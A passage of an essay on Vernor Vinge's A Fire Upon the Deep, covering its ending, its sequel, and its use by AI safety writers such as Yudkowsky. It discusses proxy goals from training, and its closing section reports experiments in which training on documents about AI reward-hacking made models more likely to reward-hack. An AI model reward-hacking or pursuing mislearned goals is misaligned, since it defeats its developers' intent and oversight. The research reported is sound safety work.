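The novel gives no final death toll. Ravna thinks that the Countermeasure will "kill a million civilizations", and that trillions of people were living peacefully above Tines World. Kara.Reviews mentions billions of deaths, and matt.sh mentions more than a million solar systems. Some people in the surge's path presumably survive, since human minds and simple computers work in the Slow Zone. But anyone who depends on antigravity or advanced automation may die within hours, and the survivors have lost contact with everyone outside their own solar system. The book ends with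 a message from a Net user at the edge of the damage who can't reach anyone on one side, or any of the known sites in the Transcend above the gap.

Kara.Reviews says the surge was "Probably not" moral but was probably necessary. The case for necessity depends on Sandor's estimate that the Blight would never burn out, because the Net could have waited out an ordinary perversion. The surge kills many people the Blight had not touched, none of whom had any say, and Pham starts it without knowing how many will die.

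The Countermeasure defeats the Blight by making its kind of mind physically impossible over a large part of the galaxy, rather than by outsmarting it. It does the same to every harmless Power there. Using it requires knowledge from a dead Power, a machine that Pham believes was designed by something greater than the Powers, and an answer from whatever he has called. None of the people in the story could have built this weapon, but they deliver and protect it. The Olsndots carry the machine away, Ravna holds the crew together, and the pilots from Sjandra Kei stop the fleet from following.

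### Is the ending a cheat?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the Countermeasure a "McGuffin", an object that matters mainly because everyone is chasing it. Kara.Reviews calls the ending almost a deus ex machina, and matt.sh complains that the heroes only send up a smoke signal and let bigger Powers solve the problem. Five of Vinge's early readers had the same worry. He listed their initials in a note beside the words "deus ex machina ending", and he wondered whether such an ending was even worse than an indecisive one. One of the five suggested that Pham find something on the freighter to use against the Blight, perhaps a virus or a way to alert something that could cause a Zone surge. The published ending is close to the second of these ideas.

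This complaint about the plot is only partly fair. Vinge mentions a second presence in the archive in the prologue, has Sandor deduce the existence of an ancient enemy, and shows the Zones behaving strangely long before the climax. The rescue also causes terrible losses. Vinge noted that readers get tired of stories where death is easy to reverse, and he cut a passage in which the children put Pham's body into coldsleep.

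The complaint is stronger if the novel is supposed to teach anything about defending against a superintelligence. Vinge put the antidote in the archive and made its unknown designers willing to help, and he never explains why it was stored with the Blight. The story gives no reason to expect an antidote anywhere else. It also doesn't show that people can't win without one, since an author who needs a cosmic ending has little reason to look for a modest solution.

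### The Children of the Sky

Vinge's sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), is set entirely on Tines World, mostly ten years later. Ravna has woken the children from the freighter and is trying to build enough industry to face what remains of the Blight's fleet. In Publishers Weekly's *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water* (2011), Vinge pointed out that the children come from a more advanced civilisation than Ravna's and now have to live in a much more primitive one.

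Many of the children don't believe her. They were in coldsleep during the disaster and have mostly her word for what happened. A faction called the Disaster Study Group decides that the fleet is coming to rescue them and that the Countermeasure, which wrecked countless civilisations, was the real evil. The earlier novel makes this look false, but its evidence came from Old One, the godshatter and the Countermeasure itself, and the children can't question any of them. Nearly half the children eventually leave to found their own settlement.

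TV Tropes notes that the book ends on a cliffhanger with several storylines cut short, and Vinge died without publishing another. Readers never learn who built the Countermeasure or whether its effect will last. The boundary shifts again and puts Tines World back in the Beyond for a few minutes, long enough for the fleet to come within an estimated twenty light-years. One of Ravna's opponents sees this on the ship's instruments, but Ravna still thinks at the end of the book that the fleet is thirty light-years away.

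## How writers on AI safety have read and used the novel

The clearest early trace of the novel in AI writing is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people to argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He posted to the mailing list of the Extropians, whom *a double feature on the extropians* describes as "techno-optimist transhumanist libertarians". Bostrom and Drexler were also members.

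### "How to Build a Power"

In September 1998, Yudkowsky announced a long design paper called *Coding a Transhuman AI* and gave it several joking alternative titles. One was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Another began "Applied Theology 101", after the subject that universities in Vinge's Beyond teach to people who deal with Powers.

Any doubt about where the words came from disappears with another essay from that year. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, discusses the Blight and Old One by name and quotes Pham asking whether "the big boys have wars". He also coined the term "Zone Barrier" for any reason why superintelligences might leave room for ordinary humans. He listed sixteen of these, rated each for plausibility and usually named a novel that it would produce. Vinge's own barrier got "Not plausible". Yudkowsky made up a physical explanation for it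 anyway, in which beings at the galactic core use up a substance that thought requires and the Blight has been stealing some. (He also found the Tines boring compared with the Powers.)

In the novel the Transcend is a place, but Yudkowsky used "Transcend Point" to mean the stage at which an AI's improvements to its own code become self-sustaining. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code, which gives it more intelligence from the same hardware. In simplified form, suppose each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is below one, the improvements shrink and add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. If *r* is one or more, their total keeps growing until something else stops it. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would reach the Transcend Point once it understood its own architecture.

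Yudkowsky credited the novel with part of this idea. In a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal* published in March 2000, he wrote that the novel's opening pages show that enhanced minds are better at enhancing intelligence. He asked what would happen if computing speeds doubled every two years and AIs running on those computers took over the research. After the first two-year doubling, the next would take one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He called such speculation half-serious. The statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, so Vinge gave Yudkowsky a vivid illustration of an older idea.

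An earlier book by Vinge set the course of Yudkowsky's life. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing Vinge's "True Names" from a library and reading on page 47 that history would reach "a kind of singularity". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. The passage is from Vinge's commentary in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a story collection published five years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

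In a January 2000 post, Yudkowsky called his website's index the "Low Beyond", probably after the inner part of the Beyond in Vinge's galaxy. He didn't explain the name in the post, but it is hard to think of another source.

Yudkowsky knew the novel well by September 1998, but that month he still wrote that he was sure "the Powers will be ethical", so the Blight probably hadn't taught him to fear superintelligence. He had begun to doubt that ethical Powers would keep anyone alive, since they might have good reasons to take humans apart for their atoms, but he didn't expect a Power with bad goals. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that as a mind becomes more intelligent, its arbitrary goals break down and rational ones replace them. He gave an 85 percent chance that there was a level of intelligence beyond which this was certain. Bostrom later claimed nearly the opposite, that almost any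 level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and Yudkowsky came to agree.

Yudkowsky now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. So those writings are good evidence of what he had read and which words he liked, but not of how he came to his present views.

### Godshatter

Eliezer Yudkowsky's most lasting borrowing from the novel is the word "godshatter", which Vinge uses for what Old One leaves in Pham as it dies. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky applies the word to human desires and asks why natural selection produced people who use contraception. Selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in spreading its genes, counting the copies its relatives carry. No human had the concept before the twentieth century, and hardly anybody is motivated by it now.

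An animal that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. Yudkowsky imagines one that works out everything else from that goal. It would eat because starving animals don't reproduce, give up sweets when they became harmful, and never invent condoms. It would investigate things without needing to be curious by nature, because it would know that ancestors who did so had left more descendants.

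Yudkowsky argues that evolution couldn't produce such an animal because it works by small changes and can't redesign a whole brain at once. Brains were learning from rewards long before any could plan far ahead. No early animal could foresee that fat eaten now would keep its young alive through the winter, so selection favoured brains that found fat delicious. Sex, status and the company of allies became rewarding in similar ways. When human ancestors learned to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already wanted. Yudkowsky writes, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." (A utility function ranks outcomes from worse to better.) People have since found ways to get many of these rewards without reproducing.

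Yudkowsky is pleased with this result. He sees no point in filling a billion galaxies with efficient replicators, and he accepts that his preference for something more interesting came from the same process.

The essay never mentions Vinge, and the word it borrows from him, "godshatter", fits only partly. In both cases something larger leaves pieces of its purpose in a human, who experiences them as motives. But Old One acts deliberately, whereas evolution has no intentions. Pham also fears losing his human personality to the godshatter, while in Yudkowsky's version the godshatter is the human personality. The most important difference is that Old One's method works. Pham carries out its plan and dies doing so, whereas people use contraception, which prevents the reproduction their motives evolved to promote.

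This matters for AI because developers also instill goals indirectly, by scoring a system's behaviour and training it to produce more of what scores well. The system might come to pursue something that merely accompanied high scores during training, as sweetness once accompanied useful calories. It could keep pursuing that even when the two no longer occurred together. Explaining the mistake to it might not help, since people who learn about inclusive genetic fitness don't start wanting it.

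The essay itself contains a good reply to this. Yudkowsky puts most of the blame on evolution being "stupid in an absolute sense", and says a human engineer would have rewritten the whole system once brains could plan. AI developers can notice a bad result, change the training and start again. They also begin with a system that has already learned a lot about what people want, whereas early brains had no concept of fitness to aim at. But training also has to make the system care about what people want, and developers can't write that in by hand any more than evolution could.

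More than a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, and the Effective Altruism Forum link to *Thou Art Godshatter*. One is a comment in the LessWrong thread on Vinge's death in March 2024. The links show how widely people have read the essay, but not how many of them have read the novel, because readers can follow the argument without it.

### Predicting a smarter opponent

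AI safety writers have also named an idea after Vinge himself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, describes how someone facing a smarter opponent can be more confident about the result than about the moves. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play equally well by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, but they knew it would try to win and had reason to expect it to succeed.

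Suppose that Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and its opponent gives each a probability of 5 percent. Arbital then imagines another program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the opponent's probabilities. The opponent makes the same forecast for both programs' next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

If Deep Blue plays *z* when its opponent expected *x*, it must have calculated that *z* gives it a better chance of winning than *x*. It has probably found something the opponent missed, so the opponent should expect to do worse than before. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably picked a bad move at random, and the opponent should expect to win sooner.

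The argument assumes the machine is competent and trying to achieve something. It also assumes a rich enough environment, because a superhuman player can't surprise anyone at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. But the observer doesn't always need to know the goal. Someone who found a huge alien machine could see that its cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. If a machine's past actions have all led to the same kind of result, the observer can guess that the result is a goal and expect more of it.

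Arbital opens with the page-47 passage that impressed Yudkowsky, so its idea about how far people can predict smarter minds comes from Vinge's remarks about his own writing. Vinge had once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *A Fire Upon the Deep* came later, but it illustrates the idea well. Sandor Arbitration Intelligence can't predict the Blight's next step, yet it works out that the Blight is searching for something. The frigate's crew expect an attack without knowing what form it will take. Ravna's comparison of humans to fish is more pessimistic than Arbital, which rejects the view that people can know nothing about smarter minds. The Blight also attacks the wrong ship, which shows that the smarter side is likely, but not certain, to win.

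A machine would face the same problem if it had to decide whether to build a smarter successor. It couldn't check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it would need to prove something general about whatever the successor might do. Arbital calls this Vingean reflection and mentions tiling agents theory as an attempt to formalise it.

### Readers since the chatbots

People on both forums who have reread Vinge in the last few years tend to see parallels to language models in his novels. Most of their examples come from the other two books in the series. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), the prequel, a controlled infection turns experts into obsessive specialists who analyse and translate for their owners, and programmers search thousands of years of old code for something useful. In *The Children of the Sky*, the refugee children grew up with machines that did much of their thinking,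 and they regard writing an algorithm by hand as work for small children. The main example these readers take from *A Fire Upon the Deep* itself is the release of the Blight by people who believed they could keep it isolated.

The resemblances to real AI that readers notice thirty years later are not evidence that the book influenced anyone who builds AI. Not all readers see the villain as a machine, either. *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, calls the Blight a "galaxy-destroying fascism virus", a description that fits the propaganda and the captured populations at least as well as it fits a rogue AI.

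### Is a novel evidence of anything?

About a month before he borrowed the word "godshatter", Yudkowsky published the standard argument against reasoning from stories, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He writes that when he tries to discuss advanced AI, people ask whether he means something like *The Terminator*. He says they treat the film like a historical case from some other planet, though they don't believe it is a prophecy.

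Yudkowsky objects that storytellers choose events because they are entertaining, and an extinction with no warning and no heroes would make a dull film. A novelist also has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrates this with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. He thinks the worst problem is that other people's imaginations stop readers from using their own.

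His most technical objection is about where a hypothesis comes from. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out a single scenario from 2<sup>100</sup> takes a hundred bits. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped about ninety-eight of those bits, acting as if only four scenarios remained when nobody has ruled out the rest.

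Yudkowsky caught himself treating Vinge's fiction as evidence about the future. Someone had remarked that Vinge didn't seem to expect brain-computer interfaces to make people much smarter, citing Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The character was evidence only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

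The main reply on LessWrong was *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, by the cryptographer Wei Dai, another former Extropian. Dai accepts that stories provide little evidence but argues that they can provide insight, by drawing people's attention to possibilities they have overlooked and should seriously consider. A perfect reasoner would have no use for fiction because it would already have thought of every hypothesis. Dai says that insights from one work of fiction published in 1992 have greatly influenced his life.

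That work is almost certainly *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The year matches, and so does the subject of the fifth insight, judging by a commenter's objection to it. The commenter argues that better computer security wouldn't stop a superintelligence, even if the world's best experts had a thousand years to redesign every computer. In the commenter's example, a superintelligent machine sent back to the 1940s would find no other computers to attack, but it could still gain power by designing weapons for a grateful government. If the identification is right, this is the best evidence that the novel changed what somebody did about AI, though it is only one person's recollection.

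Yudkowsky's own arithmetic gives Dai some support. If finding the right hypothesis is most of the work, a book that suggests a good one helps its readers a great deal. But novelists also suggest bad hypotheses, which may be just as memorable. Another commenter on Dai's post remembers getting what felt like an amazingly useful perspective from *1984*, but later decided that the book had mostly made him paranoid. A third thinks that in a sane world people would learn about the future from serious analysis, not from storytelling.

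Others found the objection to fiction too sweeping. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), on a blog that often criticised Yudkowsky and his allies, relays a reader's complaint that hard-core futurists had taken to dismissing all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. *Learning from counterfactuals* locates the benefit of fiction in the reader's own reactions, and its author reports that their responses to imaginary catastrophes still affect their decisions. One commenter there would treat fictional evidence exactly like real evidence, provided that nobody forgets which world it is about. Yudkowsky found with Tunç that this condition is harder to meet than it sounds.

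### Stories that help to make themselves true

Another complaint about books like Vinge's is that they inspire people to build the thing they warn about. The young Yudkowsky is a good example of someone so inspired, although the passage that inspired him wasn't in this novel and wasn't much of a warning. His November 1996 announcement of his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. Two years later he wrote a guide to building a Power, and its title used vocabulary from Vinge's novel about a catastrophic one. He went on to spend his career trying to prevent what he had wanted to speed up, and this is an anecdote about only one teenager.

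Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories about hostile AI and arguments about whether it will arrive. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised a newer version of the worry, suggesting that a model might learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and then behave that way.

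Early in 2025, a group working with Anthropic tested this by training models on invented documents about reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. The documents did not show how to do it. Models trained on claims that Claude, Anthropic's AI, tends to reward-hack became more likely to do so, though ordinary later training removed the most serious behaviour.

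In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving well or badly. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

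These results support Turner's general idea, at least for fairly small models. Neither experiment tested *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and other models wrote the added documents for the experiments. A single novel is a tiny part of the trillions of words in a modern training set. If text about hostile AI affects a model, thousands of forum posts about the danger, many of them by people who admire Vinge, probably matter more than the Blight.
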